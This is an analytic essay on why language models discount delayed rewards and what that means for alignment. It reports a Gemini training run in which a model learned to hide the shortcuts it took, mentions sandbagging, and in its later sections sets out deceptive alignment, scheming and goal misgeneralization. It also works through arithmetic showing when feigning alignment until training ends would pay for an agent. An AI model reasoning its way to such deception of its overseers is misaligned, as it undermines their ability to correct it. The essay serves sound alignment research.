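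A better test would keep the sums and delays fixed and change only how patient the model is, for example by giving it personas that demand different amounts in return for waiting. Researchers could look for a signal that tracks the measured indifference point, check that a text encoder can't predict that point equally well, and patch the signal from a patient run into an impatient one. If the patched model also waited longer for rewards other than money, the model's understanding of the question would no longer be enough to explain the signal.

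## Where untrained preferences come from

A model's choices about delay could come from the people who wrote its training text, from the assistant character it learned to play, or from the rewards it received in post-training. They could also come from text that other models wrote, or be an accidental effect of some training detail. These causes can act together, but they differ in when discounting should appear during training and what should change it.

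| Possible cause | Why the model would discount | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writers | People discount, and their writing reflects it | The base model already discounts, and k depends on whom it is portraying |
| The assistant persona | The model answers as a helpful adviser would | k shifts when post-training creates the persona and again when a prompt replaces it |
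| Generalization from post-training rewards | Raters like quick, direct answers, and the habit spreads to money | k rises during training on human ratings |
| A training detail, such as a length penalty | Training charges the model for every token it writes | k rises with the size of the penalty |
| Data from other models | The model copies another model's discounting | k moves toward that of the model that wrote the data |

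If models learn to discount by imitating human text, their discount curves should be hyperbolic, since human choices mostly follow such a curve, but imitation doesn't predict a particular rate. The training text includes impulsive characters, pension advice and research papers on discounting, so there is no single rate for a model to copy. The persona a model adopts may determine which of these sources it draws on.

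### Similar preferences in different models

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences. They compared models' utilities for the same 500 outcomes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of utilities are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose with scores on the MMLU knowledge test, even between models from different families. The researchers suspect the cause is pretraining on overlapping data.

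Models from different developers may share preferences because they are trained on much of the same public text. But developers also use similar post-training methods. Many follow OpenAI's InstructGPT approach, ask raters to favor helpful and harmless answers, and fine-tune on responses from other companies' models. Any of these practices could make the finished models agree more than their base models did.

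Less noise could also produce some of the convergence. If two models had identical underlying utilities but half the variation in each model's measured utilities were random, their measured similarity would be only about 0.5. If a tenth were random, it would be about 0.9. Larger models answer more consistently, so their measured utilities would become more alike even if their underlying values did not.

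The models' political preferences are harder to explain by shared training text alone. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models about 150 US policy proposals, most had similar preferences, in line with earlier reports that language models lean left. Public text covers the political spectrum, so either post-training or the selection of training text probably contributed to the lean.

Comparing base models from several companies would help explain why their finished assistants have similar preferences. If the base models already agree about as closely as the assistants do, shared training text is a good explanation. If the agreement appears only after post-training, post-training is a better one.

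Models' discount rates for money haven't clearly converged yet, even though models agree about outcomes in general. In *EconEvals*, the discount rates of the newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models differed at least as much as those of their predecessors.

### Playing a heroin user

The most direct evidence for imitation comes from asking a model to play different people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compared two Qwen3 models' Kirby scores when they played an ordinary adult with their scores when they played a heroin user in treatment.

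| Chooser | k per day, ordinary adult | k per day, heroin user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 |
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 |

Probably no developer has rewarded a model for portraying heroin users as less patient than other people. But research on addiction reports this difference, and stories about addiction often show it. A model that learned from such text could reproduce the difference when a prompt calls for it, with no further training.

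However, this shows only that the models can imitate an impatient person when asked, and their default discounting could still have another source. The imitation is also poor in absolute terms. When Qwen3-4B played a heroin user, it was about six times as patient as the real heroin users and about three times as patient as the human controls.

The match between the ratios may be partly due to chance. The Kirby items fall at nine levels of k, each about 2.5 times the one below, so a 1.6-fold rise is less than one level, and a few changed answers could produce it. Under titration, the heroin persona raised Qwen3-4B's median k from 0.018 to 0.033, again close to the human ratio, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.057 to 0.002. Each Qwen3-8B figure is based on only eight or nine flip points.

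Qwen3-8B also played the role inconsistently when it reasoned before choosing. It usually chose to wait, as practice in self-control, but once took $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days, writing both that the money could help with "buying drugs" and that it needed the money to avoid relapse. Imitation is a hard explanation to refute here because the training text contains both kinds of story, so it can explain either choice after the fact.

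A stricter test would use many groups whose discount rates psychologists have measured, including some whose rates contradict the stereotype. If a model's discount rate, k, followed the measurements, the model would probably have learned it from research or accurate descriptions of behavior. If k followed the stereotypes, popular writing would be the likelier source. Neither result would explain the model's default rate unless its default persona also fit the pattern.

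### Before and after post-training

The best evidence on pretraining comes from an experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) that swapped the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds.

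They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as framing and loss aversion. For each bias, they compared answers to two matched prompts, one of which contained something that tends to sway people. An anchoring prompt, for example, first asked whether the model would allocate more than 74 percent of a budget, then asked how much it would allocate. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model was swayed in the expected direction.

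The models' biases clustered mainly by base model. If the fine-tuning data had caused the biases, the models trained on Tulu-2 should have resembled each other, whichever base model they came from. The silhouette score, which is higher when the members of a group are more similar to each other than to outsiders, was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Grouping by base model also worked better for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

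Even the groups based on pretraining overlapped a great deal, since their silhouette score was well below the maximum of 1. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the result doesn't show that human writers were the source. The main experiment used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones, and this may limit how much fine-tuning can change. The Llama 2 and Mistral comparison partly addresses this concern, because those models were fully fine-tuned.

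The base models showed little bias before fine-tuning. On the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to sure outcomes, OLMo went from 0.00 to −0.13 with its original fine-tuning, while T5 went from 0.09 to 0.17. After the fine-tuning swap, most versions of each base model kept their original direction. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out tendencies that came from pretraining. So if a base model shows no discounting and the finished assistant does, pretraining could still be the source.

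In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about opinions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. At regular intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

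Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers it gave about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was already near its peak after 9 percent of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These changes matched the data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset is meant to teach opinions, so no one deliberately trained these values.

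Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on human preferences with three common methods. Two of the methods raised support for action on climate change by 20 and 27 points, so the researchers' conclusion that this training hardly changed the values is a little too strong. Most changes were smaller, though, probably because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in style. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite positions, one method raised support on immigration by 53 points. PPO, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, still had almost no effect because it penalizes drifting from the starting model.

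This weakens the idea that models learn impatience directly from human ratings, unless the rated answers often differ in how patient they are. Cook and colleagues propose that rewards for quick answers make models impatient, but that would also require a style of answering to change choices about money. OpenAI's goblin case shows that a rewarded style can spread to new settings, but not that it can produce a discount rate.

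Google DeepMind researchers found in 2026 that training after supervised fine-tuning also contributed little to several safety-related traits in Gemini. They applied only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the finished models. The two sets of models were very similar in how often they refused requests, made poor choices in alignment dilemmas and cheated on a programming task. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or later Geminis. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. And if the fine-tuning data include answers from earlier finished models, they could pass on effects of those models' reinforcement learning.

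No published study seems to have tracked a discount rate from a base model through each stage of post-training. The two detailed studies suggest different predictions about what such a study would find. A model can copy an opinion directly from fine-tuning answers, but those answers rarely show a bias like the certainty effect as openly. Chat data probably contain plenty of advice about saving but few choices between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year. Models might therefore learn what to recommend during fine-tuning but get the rest of their behavior around delayed rewards from pretraining.

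### Length penalties and a traced side effect

Some developers penalize long responses to save computing power. A simple version of the reward is

R = C − λL

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the number of tokens, and λ is the charge per token. If λ is 0.0001, writing another 2,000 tokens to check an answer costs 0.2. It pays only if checking raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. This teaches a model to economize on its own output, and the habit might conceivably spread to other kinds of waiting.

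A fixed charge for waiting would be easy to mistake for hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a model subtracts c dollars for each month of delay, D. It is indifferent between $1,000 now and a later sum X when

X − cD = 1,000

Dividing by 1,000 gives the later sum as a multiple of the immediate one:

M = 1 + (c / 1,000) × D

If a model requires a fixed extra c dollars for each month it waits for $1,000, its choices fit the hyperbolic formula exactly, with k = c / 1,000. A model that required $100 a month would therefore appear to have a k of 0.1 per month in the test that Mazeika and colleagues used. Lowering the immediate sum to $100 would help distinguish a fixed charge from a constant discount rate, because the charge would make k rise tenfold, to 1 per month. People also discount small sums more steeply, so a modest rise in k could come from imitating them, but a rise in exact proportion would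 suggest a fixed charge.

No one seems to have tested whether a length penalty changes choices about money, but researchers have traced another side effect of training to its cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

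*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

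The model learned a habit of concealment here, which differs from a preference among outcomes. But the comparison run provides the kind of evidence that is missing for discounting. Researchers could test the length penalty by training copies of one model that differ only in λ and measuring k in each.

### Traits passed from model to model

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, and they can pick up values from it. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the dataset's responses, tended to avoid taking sides. Similarly, a model that learned from another model's financial advice could become more patient. Learning from other models' text would also make different companies' models more alike, without any direct influence from human text.

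Untrained preferences may also come from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model receives a prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favorite animal. In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

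In principle, a teacher model with a high discount rate could pass it on in this way, even through data about geometry or computer code. But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They repeated the experiment with open models, using 10,000 lists of numbers for each dataset, and varied the rank of the LoRA update, which controls how many weights training adds. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000 added weights.

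The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, a Qwen model chose wolves 8.9 percent of the time. After training at the best rank, it chose them 50 percent of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, which told the model it was Qwen, and about 13 percent of the time without that prompt. Some preferences didn't transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

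These limits may not apply everywhere, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But a preference that vanishes when the system prompt changes is unlikely to be a stable discount rate. Discounting is more likely to spread through open imitation of another model's advice.

### An experiment to find the source

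Researchers could settle much of this by changing how people in the training text choose between sooner and later rewards, while keeping post-training the same and measuring k at every stage. They would prepare three versions of one pretraining dataset: one in which people usually wait for the later reward, one in which they usually take the sooner one, and one that keeps the original choices. A language model would have to reword the passages in all three versions, since otherwise its style would appear in only two of them.

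The passages should describe what people do and rarely state a discount rate. The researchers should also remove the Kirby questionnaire and academic papers on discounting, so that a model can't recall the human results. They would then train several models from scratch on each version, because Itzhak and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change some bias scores considerably. The experiment would be expensive because the models would need to be large enough to make consistent choices.

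The researchers would then give every model the same fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. They would measure k by titration after pretraining and after each of these stages. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the test could compare the probabilities of two endings to a sentence about someone choosing between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year. This measures what the model expects a character to do, so the later stages would need both this test and a direct question. Otherwise, the effect of changing the format could be mistaken for a change in patience.

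The result could be expressed as the share of the original difference that survives post-training:

share = ln(k of impatient model ÷ k of patient model, at the end) / ln(the same ratio, after pretraining)

Suppose the two base models have k of 0.2 and 0.02 per month, and the finished models have 0.06 and 0.03. The ratio between the two models' k values is 10 before training is finished and 2 after, so the share is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 30 percent.

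| What happens to k | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The base models differ, and most of the difference survives | Imitation of the pretraining text |
| The base models differ, but fine-tuning brings them together | The persona or the fine-tuning data |
| k rises in every model during training on human ratings | Generalization from those ratings |
| The base models look alike, but the finished models differ | A tendency from pretraining that fine-tuning brings out |
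| The models never differ | Something other than described choices about delay |

If post-training turned out to affect these preferences, a second round of experiments could keep the pretraining text fixed and vary the fine-tuning data, who wrote it, or the length penalty. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

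A version that needs less compute would continue training an existing base model on invented documents about patient or impatient people, much as Kumar and colleagues did with documents about why people use AI. If k changed, that would show text can change discounting, though text at the end of pretraining may have more influence than the same text spread throughout it. If k didn't change, the reason might be that the model had already been trained on too much text about money for the new documents to matter.

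## What discounting shows about training objectives and learned values

No one has traced a model's discounting to its source, but the fact that models discount at all can look like proof that developers don't control what their models come to value. The argument has four steps:

1. No training objective rewards a model for discounting delayed outcomes.
2. Models discount delayed outcomes in a stable way.
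3. A stable disposition that guides choices is a value.
4. So training objectives do not determine which values a model learns.

If the conclusion is true, a developer could choose a good objective, train a model that scores well on it and still get a model with bad values. The conclusion is probably true, but discounting is weak evidence for it. Experiments with much simpler systems are better evidence.

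### Prediction can reward discounting

The claim that no objective rewards discounting overlooks prediction. A base model learns to predict what people wrote, and people often write about taking money early. Suppose the training text contains many passages in which someone chooses between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year, and 70 percent of these people take the $1,000. Training scores predictions by their log probability, so a model that gives the $1,000 a probability of 0.7 has an average score of

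0.7 × ln(0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3) = −0.61

A model that expects nearly everyone to wait, and gives the $1,000 a probability of only 0.1, has an average score of

0.7 × ln(0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.9) = −1.64

Training rewards the model for predicting text accurately. Where the text describes impatient people, the model is therefore rewarded for predicting impatient choices, even though the developers never meant to reward impatience.

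*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms for locating this kind of gap. The base objective is the quantity that training improves. The mesa-objective is the goal, if any, that the trained system itself pursues (*mesa* is intended as the opposite of *meta*). Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the developers want, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. If prediction explains discounting, the gap is an outer one, because the model learned what the objective rewarded and the developers hadn't foreseen what that would include. The four-step argument would then fail, because it needs an inner gap.

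However, predicting that a character will take the money is different from preferring to take it. The same objective also rewards predicting that a careful saver will wait. It doesn't determine which of the two the assistant will resemble, and fine-tuning data probably contain few examples that would. The narrower claim that no known objective rewards an assistant for discounting in its own choices therefore still holds, but only provisionally, given the evidence that models imitate people.

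### From regular answers to a value

A simpler objection to the claim that models discount stably is that the measured rates change with the wording, the sums and the person the model is choosing for. Preferences in other areas change too. Cook and colleagues got models to make choices that were more profitable for the models, both by reframing the prompt and by steering them with control vectors.

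A change in a model's answers counts most against a stable preference when nothing relevant to the choice has changed. A control vector that removes a preference for equal splits doesn't show that the preference was unstable beforehand, just as a drug that suppresses appetite doesn't show that the patient was never hungry. A stable disposition can also depend on circumstances, as when someone spends freely on holiday and saves carefully at home every year for decades. Discount rates have not passed the test of staying the same when only irrelevant details change, so the evidence supports only the claim that some models discount regularly within one kind of question.

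A model may also answer consistently without holding a value. Mikaelson and colleagues would expect an AI that cared about its own welfare to have coherent preferences about consequences for itself, and to trade those consequences off against other things according to the preferences' intensity. Without such trade-offs, its choices could be convincing mimicry. By the same standard, a model that values early rewards should give something up to get results sooner in its own work, and no experiment has shown a model doing this because it discounts. Stated preferences in general have had weak and uneven effects on how well models work, although they predict the advice models give. Slama and colleagues studied the question out of concern about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but they did not measure it.

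Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a bottle cap. A person designed the cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some internal criterion, the mesa-objective. An observer can also infer a "behavioral objective", the goal that a system's behavior appears to serve, and on a loose enough reading even a brick has one. A discount curve fitted to a model's answers describes behavior in this way. It doesn't show that the model computes a value for each sum, reduces it according to the delay and picks the larger result.

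The behavioral description is enough for some purposes. A model that steers millions of savers toward early withdrawals does the same damage whether or not it runs an internal search. But the description is a poor guide to behavior in new situations, where a hidden value would matter most. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer's behavior in unfamiliar circumstances to follow its mesa-objective, because it uses that objective to choose its actions.

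### A coin at the end of the level

Even if discounting counted as a value, the argument would add little to what researchers already know from cases where they control both the objective and the training data.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that learns to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. During training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to either, and we can't predict which from its training score. They call a system pseudo-aligned if its goal matches the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children, though they warn that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

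In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the effect in real agents. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

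Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. This remedy is the strongest evidence that the objective alone doesn't determine the goal. The agents learned different goals even though the reward for the coin was 10 in both cases and only the levels differed.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had apparently learned to look for the color rather than the shape, although nothing in the reward favored either.

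In a third game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys were useless, and collecting them delayed the reward, which lowered the agents' time-discounted return. By hoarding keys, the agents acted more patiently than a discounted objective would favor.

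Later work reproduced the CoinRun result and added to the remedies. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins scattered over the last 20 percent of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) kept the coin at the end of every training level and changed the learning method instead. A standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An alternative agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

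These agents were far smaller than language models and learned from scratch, so their failure rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. But their failures show that a system can score well on an objective while learning something else.

The CoinRun result is convincing because Langosco and colleagues knew that the agents had confused the coin with the end of the level, and could separate the two. No one knows what similar confusion would explain a model's discounting. Rewarding short answers may have led the model to prefer getting money sooner. Developers could test this by adapting the remedy for CoinRun. They would add a few percent of training tasks in which a longer answer earns a higher reward, and see whether the model's discount rate falls.

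### What a reward does to a model

Alex Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward plays a mechanical role in training. When an agent receives a reward, training adjusts its network so that the kind of computation that led to the reward becomes more likely to run again in similar situations. The agent never has to think about reward for this to happen. Turner rejects an assumption behind much of this debate. Researchers often talk as if an agent learned from reward what is good, so that a well-trained agent would try to get as much reward as possible.

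Suppose a person trains a robot to put trash in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and carry it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to realize it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason it would want to, because its past training reinforced decisions about trash, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash in the bin.

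Turner argues that although training selects agents with high reward, it won't necessarily select agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a red goal, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching goals and for reaching red things. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to explore thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

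The essay's scope is narrower than its title suggests. It covers methods such as PPO that adjust an agent's behavior directly, and Turner had not yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. That omission matters now because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before it receives any reward, so reward-seeking reasoning could be present from the start and training could strengthen it. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* also reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. The objection is most plausible for systems that plan by searching explicitly for actions with high predicted reward.

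On Turner's view, the four-step argument reaches a true conclusion through odd reasoning. An objective never specifies what a model should want, so it is odd to call discounting surprising because no objective called for it. It is more useful to ask which computations training strengthened, and on what examples. Turner's view also gives another reason not to look for impatience in γ, the discount factor in reinforcement learning. Even a γ well below 1 would only change how strongly training reinforces each step. The agent might come to care about early reward, or about something else, such as keys.

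### Why time horizons matter for risk

A model with the wrong values is more dangerous if it can hide them until it no longer needs to. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model does well in training because it expects training to change its goal if it does badly.

In one example, an agent moves around a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The task runs five times, and training can modify the agent only after the first two runs. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three. An agent that understands this will go to A until training ends and then go to B.

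Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this behavior. The system's goal must extend past the next update to its parameters, it must know roughly what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Time preference affects the first condition, because an agent that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and the developers would see the problem at once.

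The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), draws the distinction in terms of an episode, the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. A model with a within-episode goal is indifferent, in practice, to anything that happens later. Its goal needn't mention time. For example, the model might want its answer to be honest and not care what the answer leads to. A beyond-episode goal also covers later consequences. For example, a model might want to get gold coins "over all time" when training rewarded only the coins in each episode.

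Myopia in this sense is different from steep discounting. A myopic agent gives zero weight to everything after the episode, while even a steep hyperbolic discounter gives some weight to every date, however distant.

### How a model could come to care about the distant future

Training gives a model no direct reason to pursue outcomes after the episode ends, and it penalizes a model that sacrifices reward to pursue them. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem but instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the century. Even if the letter made a solution more likely, the model would get a poor score, and training would discourage it from writing such letters.

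Most long-term goals would be harder to detect than this, though. Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting them is that goals don't come with time limits by default. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for a model to learn, and nothing in it makes the problem stop mattering after five minutes. Adding a limit takes extra work, and developers may not know how to do it.

Developers may not be able to state a goal's time limit in terms the model uses. A model might learn that it has 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens, which Carlsmith calls "model time", but an episode also takes up calendar time. A user may take a week to reply, and training may pause and resume, so a limit in clicks doesn't translate into a date. A goal that stayed within the episode during training could extend well beyond it once the model is deployed.

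Long-term goals could also appear when a model reflects on itself. Early training may produce a jumble of habits and impulses that favor collecting coins, and the model may later decide that it "really wants" as many coins as possible, forever. Some people have adopted very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics. Carlsmith is wary of relying on that comparison, since many people never reflect in this way and others do but still choose short-term goals.

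In these cases, training fails to remove a long-term goal. Carlsmith also considers whether training could create one because it improves the score. Suppose a model is curious, its curiosity slightly lowers its reward, and it understands that it is in training. If it began to care about satisfying its curiosity years from now, it would have a reason to cooperate for now, and its score would rise. But training works by tiny adjustments, each of which normally has to improve the score, and making the model care about its curiosity slightly further into the future may not be enough to make it cooperate. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting a few synapses slightly to make someone who mostly wants to spend time with family devote themselves to the far future. He doesn't rule it out, because small steps in a space with billions of dimensions can lead to unexpected places.

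Developers may also give models long-term goals on purpose. They might train on month-long episodes. Carlsmith suggests this would accustom a model to thinking about distant consequences, even though it wouldn't directly reward concern for what happens years later. Year-long episodes would be too slow for training a model to maximize a company's annual profit, so developers could instead judge each short piece of work by whether it seems likely to raise profit later. If that succeeds, the model pursues a goal that extends far beyond its episodes. Because the judges are guessing about the future, they may fail to distinguish a model that wants the company to prosper from one that wants it to prosper even if that harms outsiders.

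A model can also acquire a time horizon more directly, through imitation. When it plays a founder with a twenty-year plan, it may adopt the plan's horizon as part of the character, for as long as the role lasts.

### Myopia as protection

The case for keeping models myopic is that a myopic model has nothing to gain from deception. It won't accept a worse result now to preserve its goal for later, so any bad goal it has should show up in testing, where developers can correct it. Carlsmith adds that developers have a good chance of removing long-term goals before a model understands that it is in training. For example, they can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and train it to refuse. Once the model knows that the offer is a test, it may refuse just to pass.

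An early experiment shows why testing for myopia is difficult. Evan Murphy and a coauthor (2022) defined myopia more narrowly, as choosing each token without regard to the tokens that will follow. They asked OpenAI models to choose at random between an abusive answer labeled A and a friendly one labeled B. Three of four InstructGPT models leaned toward the friendly answer's letter, while the base models showed almost no preference. Since the letters are harmless, the InstructGPT models seemed to be looking ahead to the text they would have to write after each one. But Murphy and the coauthor later noticed that a myopic model could behave the same way, because the letter A might pick up a bad association from the abuse printed beside it.

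The same ambiguity affects discounting experiments. A model that answers "B" to a question about money in five years may be planning for that date or only giving the answer that fits the preceding text. Whether it chooses the earlier or later sum, its choice is therefore poor evidence of myopia or a long-term goal.

Myopia also may not be enough, because a model that looks only a short way ahead can still do serious harm in that time. Carlsmith points out that if episodes last a month, a model that cares only about its reward would have an incentive to join an attempt to take over the reward process, provided the attempt paid off within the month. Companies also want agents that can run projects for months, and an agent that ignored everything after today would be bad at that work. The buyers in SMB Bench lost customers by neglecting costs a few weeks away, whatever the cause of the neglect.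 A developer who trains agents to stop neglecting such costs may also remove some of the protection that myopia provides.

### Waiting for a larger prize

A discount rate might still offer partial protection by making a model unwilling to wait long for a larger prize. Take an agent that can have 100 units of something it values now or 1,000 in five years, which is 1,825 days. If it discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.0016 per day, the Kirby score of several models, the later prize is worth

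1,000 / (1 + 0.0016 × 1,825) = 255

and the agent waits. With k = 0.013 per day, the score of Kirby's human controls, the later prize is worth

1,000 / (1 + 0.013 × 1,825) = 40

and the agent takes the 100. The two are equal at k = 0.0049. If the 100 stands for a small advantage that would expose the agent's goal, and the 1,000 for what it could achieve after years of good behavior, the patient agent is the more dangerous one.

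But the impatient agent's restraint is fragile. If both prizes were at least 126 days further off, it too would prefer to wait for the 1,000. If it foresaw that this preference would reverse as the prizes drew nearer, and restricted its later choices, it would wait the five years.

A large enough prize also overcomes the discount, and how large depends on the shape of the discount curve. The table shows how many times larger a later prize must be than an immediate one to make waiting worthwhile. The exponential agent's rate gives it the same discount at five years as the impatient hyperbolic agent.

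| Wait | Hyperbolic, k = 0.0016 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.9 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 years | 13 | 96 | 374,000 |
| 50 years | 30 | 238 | 85 trillion |

Almost no reward could persuade an exponential agent with this discount rate to wait 50 years. The hyperbolic agent would need a reward only 238 times as large as an immediate one, and control over a company or country could easily be worth more than that to an agent with ambitious goals.

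The grid example shows the same weakness when the prize recurs. Let the agent discount by k per run, with the first run counting as now. Going straight to B is worth 1. Waiting for training to end is worth

1/(1 + 2k) + 1/(1 + 3k) + 1/(1 + 4k)

which is 1.23 at k = 0.5 and 0.78 at k = 1, so the agent deceives only if k is below about 0.7. But that assumes just three runs after training. With five, waiting is worth 1.09 even at k = 1. The hyperbolic sum grows without limit as runs are added, so for any k there is some number of runs that makes deception pay. At k = 10, an extraordinarily impatient rate, it takes about 36,000 runs, and a popular assistant has more conversations than that in a day. An exponential agent that multiplies the weight by 0.6 at each run would never find waiting worthwhile, because its sum can't exceed 0.9.

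These calculations assume an agent with a clear goal and a full understanding of its position, and no one has shown that current models have both. Still, the calculations are a reason not to treat a high hyperbolic k as a safety feature.

### Money and a model's own goals

The numbers for k also come from questions about money, and a model's discount rate for money may have nothing to do with how it treats its own goals, if it has any. Money that arrives sooner can be spent or earn interest sooner, and a promised payment may never arrive. These reasons to want money early wouldn't apply to, say, a finished proof. People can spend every paycheck within a week and still care deeply about their grandchildren. Carlsmith mentions people who discount the future only to the extent that it is uncertain or beyond their influence. Someone like that might take $100 today from an unreliable payer and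 still work for decades on a project whose results they will never see.

Another problem is that discounting experiments describe delays in days and years, while a goal learned in training might be sensitive to tokens or turns. A discount parameter (k) of 0.013 per day has no obvious meaning for a model that tracks how many steps it has left. In many experiments, the money also isn't the model's own.

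However, some evidence suggests that patience about plans and patience about money have a common basis inside the model. Mráz and Shenk built their steering vector from answers about plans, and it changed a model's choices about money. Patience about money might therefore transfer to other goals, but this experiment didn't measure whether it does. Researchers could get closer to measuring this by replacing the money in a titration with things a model might want for their own sake, such as one solved problem now or several in five years, and by having the model do some of the work it chose. Until they do, a model's k for money, whether low or high, isn't evidence of whether it is scheming.

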